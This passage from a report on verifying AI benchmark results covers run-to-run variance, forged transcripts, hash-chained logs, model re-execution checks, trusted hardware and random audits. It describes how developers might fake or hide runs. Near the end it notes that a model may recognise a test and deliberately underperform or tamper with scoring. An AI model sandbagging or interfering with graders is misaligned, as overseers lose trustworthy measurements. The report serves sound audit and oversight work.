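| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |
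| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| LiveMCPBench, 95 tasks | 69.4% | 5.4 points | 4.7 points |

If the binomial model were right, ten runs as similar as DeepSWE-preview's would occur only about once in 100 tries. An inspector who relied on the binomial model might accuse an honest developer.

The LiveMCPBench scores varied slightly more than the binomial model predicts. This could be chance, but tasks are not always independent. For example, a network fault can make many tasks fail in the same run. LiveMCPBench also uses an AI grader that writes new marking criteria each time, which adds variation.

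The safest approach is to repeat the benchmark several times and measure the spread of the scores. The error bar in a developer's report may be the wrong comparison, because it often includes uncertainty about which questions the benchmark happened to contain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which the probabilities of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions, which stays the same when the test is repeated.

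Results for individual tasks are more useful than totals. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 science questions four times. It got 42 right every time and 40 wrong every time, and its results on the other 118 varied. If a developer invented extra runs by changing results at random, some results would also change on the 82 questions that had been consistent. An inspector could detect this by comparing the reported runs with new ones.

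### Copied transcripts, speed and cost

Two long transcripts of the same task should almost never be identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the software always chooses the model's top-ranked token. If two supposedly separate attempts at a long programming task match word for word, copying is a likely explanation. But some harnesses reuse saved answers to cut costs, and one-letter answers to multiple-choice questions will often match by chance.

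The capacity check for dry-labbing also works on transcripts. Suppose the log shows that a model generated 60,000 tokens in one minute. If the hardware can generate at most 200 tokens a second for one transcript, the attempt should have taken at least five minutes. The inspector must count only generated tokens, because models process input much faster, and must check each transcript separately, because a data centre can run hundreds at once.

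Computing bills may reveal unreported runs. The 60,000 attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 each. At that rate, one run of 500 tasks uses about 213 million tokens. If a developer reports one run but the bill shows a billion tokens for the same harness, the inspector should ask about the rest, though some may have been used to fix bugs.

A developer that owns its computers may have no such bill. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes compute accounting, in which the work a developer declares must add up to the capacity of its data centres. This could help reveal a large hidden training run but is much less promising for evaluations. At a few dollars per million tokens, a hidden run of 500 tasks would cost only several hundred dollars, too little to stand out in a data centre's total.

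### Sealed logs

A list of runs is better evidence if the developer cannot change it later. In a hash chain, each log entry has a hash calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody deletes a run, the next entry's hash no longer matches, and a program can find the break. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype.

A developer that controls the whole log can still delete run 3 and recalculate every later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept by its operator does not, by itself, remove the need to trust the operator. The developer can make such changes detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but if the developer later changes the entries it covers, their recalculated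 hash won't match the one the outsider holds. If the Moscow laboratory had deposited a hash of its database every day, setting back the clock would not have hidden the later changes.

Sealed logs are an established technique. *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, notes that Certificate Transparency already uses them across the internet to publicly record the certificates that identify websites. Researchers have also tried them in AI evaluation. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), the software wrote a log entry before and after each request to a model and stored hashes of the request and response. An interrupted run could resume only if its log matched the beginning of a plan fixed in advance.

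None of this helps if a run never enters the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another sealed-log system, explicitly does not guarantee that its log is complete. A developer could run the benchmark five times on a computer without the logging software, then enter only the best run in the log.

Two proposals aim to close this gap. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) would make developers register each test before it starts. Every test would use up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, even if the developer abandoned it halfway. This would discourage repeated attempts but wouldn't stop a developer from testing in secret first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record hashes of the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device would not directly prevent hidden work inside, and someone could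 memorise a score such as "62%" and take it out of the building unrecorded.

A simpler defence is for the inspector to bring new tasks, which the developer cannot have tried beforehand, and watch the run.

### Testing a transcript against the stored model

A model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so the same weights, preceding text and seed should produce the same token again.

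Rounding can cause a model to give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions can depend on the type of graphics chip (GPU) and on how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and all the text after that may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 repetitions of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers.

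Their method avoids the problem by feeding the recorded transcript through the model instead of generating the answer again. At each point, the inspector checks which token the software would have chosen next, so a near tie affects only one token. Checking is also often three to five times faster than generating, because the model can process many tokens of a finished text at once.

Suppose the recorded token has a total of 14.01 and the inspector's copy picks another token with a total of 14.02. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the recorded token's total were only 9.30, the gap would be 4.72, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The method averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

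Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, and more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the stated model from a compressed version that stored each weight in 4 bits. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For the largest model, the standard version of the method could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, so an inspector should use the same hardware as the developer where possible.

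These experiments tested for wrong models and settings, but the method should also help detect forged transcripts, which they did not test. If somebody replaced a wrong answer with the right one, the new tokens would probably show large gaps. The inspector should look for individual large gaps as well as the average, because a short edit among thousands of genuine tokens could barely change the average. The check may also expose a developer that put the answer in the prompt and later deleted it from the record, since the model's tokens would fit the edited prompt poorly.

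To check a transcript by rerunning the model, the inspector needs the weights, the seed and the exact method of choosing tokens, so outsiders cannot check a closed model this way. The developer could also try many seeds and report the best run, so the inspector should choose the seed. Rerunning the model does not confirm what its tools returned. If a transcript records that a program passed all 12 hidden tests, the inspector must run those tests again.

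Developers can also store fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced one such method, and a later version by Karvonen and colleagues could recognise the 4-bit model from just two tokens. A fingerprint shows that the model processed the text but doesn't prove that the model wrote it, because a forger could feed invented text through the genuine model and store the resulting fingerprint.

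Another option is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical output in 1,000 runs but produced about 61.5% fewer tokens per second. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. That slowdown may be acceptable for evaluations, which are a small part of a developer's computing. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that makes output exactly repeatable only where users need it. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), many setups on Nvidia chips don't need to slow down. The developer only has to record details such as the chip model and how many requests the chip processed together. Regulators could easily add these details to the records they require.

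### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

If a developer refuses to let an inspector hold its model's weights, they can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The developer can load its model and the inspector can load secret test questions without either seeing the other's files. The chip signs a statement with hashes of the software it loaded, a process called attestation.

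*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that publishes a signed record linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. A prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model. It used ordinary processors and generated 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a GPU outside the protected environment. It also needed a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

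Protection slows newer GPUs much less because it is built in. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that it lowered tokens per second by 11.5% to 21.1%. For the more recent B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of only 1% to 3% with careful configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be useful.

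Cost therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Attestation also shows only that one run took place as described, so it can't rule out other runs.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the manufacturer, because it proves mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applied such proofs to benchmark results, but the computation required grows with the size of the model and the number of questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none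 of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs, and rated them as still requiring research and development.

Proving only a random part of the calculation takes much less computation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided one run of a model with 70 billion weights into 163 parts. They sealed the values passing between the parts, then proved the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46. But if only one of the 161 middle parts were false, the audit would have less than a 2% chance (3 in 161) of selecting it, and reaching a 50% chance would take 37 independent audits.

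The sealing must come before the random choice. A dishonest developer that can predict which parts the audit will select can keep changing its false values until the audit misses them. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2.

### Checking transcripts at random

The same order works for transcripts. The developer deposits hashes of all 500, and only then does the inspector choose which to check.

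Suppose the model really scored 57%, and the developer faked 25 successes to reach 62%. Then 5% of the transcripts are false. If a check always detects a false transcript, the inspector can check 60 different transcripts and have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one, because the chance that all 60 are genuine is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The inspector needs only about 34 checks when sampling from the 310 reported successes, because all the false transcripts must be among them. On a hacking test, where the developer may want a low score, the inspector should sample the failures instead.

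Real checks may miss some forgeries. If each check has only a 50% chance of detecting a false transcript, the chance that 60 checks across all 500 transcripts will find at least one falls to about 79%. Rare forgeries are also harder to find. If only five of the 500 transcripts are false, the inspector needs about 225 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one, although five false transcripts would raise the score by only one point.

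*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes random re-running on a much larger scale to check what developers declare about their computing. For a benchmark, the inspector would recalculate the model's tokens, rerun its tools and regrade the answer. Researchers have tried the first step on open models, but no one appears to have applied the whole procedure to a leading developer's evaluation records.

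### Genuine records can still mislead

A developer that wants its model to look harmless can give it a weak test. If the model gets ten minutes and no tools for a hacking task that needs an hour, it will probably fail, and the transcripts will be authentic. The inspector has to judge whether the settings were reasonable or run a stronger test.

The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. Comparing the hashes of the two weights files would show whether they are the same, but customers can only send requests and read the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies how outsiders might detect a substituted model, considers providers that try to evade benchmarks. For example, a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send them to a better model.

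Even the right model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and the logs will then accurately record a misleading result. Comparing the test transcripts with transcripts from ordinary use might reveal the difference, but recomputing the model's test outputs would only confirm that the model wrote them. A model may also interfere with the scoring, so the grader and logs should be kept where it cannot change them.

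A language model can forge a convincing transcript of solving a programming problem, with mistakes, corrections and plausible times. An inspector who has the tested model's weights and the seed can check whether that model would have written the transcript. If the developer has deleted the weights, the inspector can still run the final program and compare the transcript with sealed logs and bills, but can't directly test whether the model wrote it.
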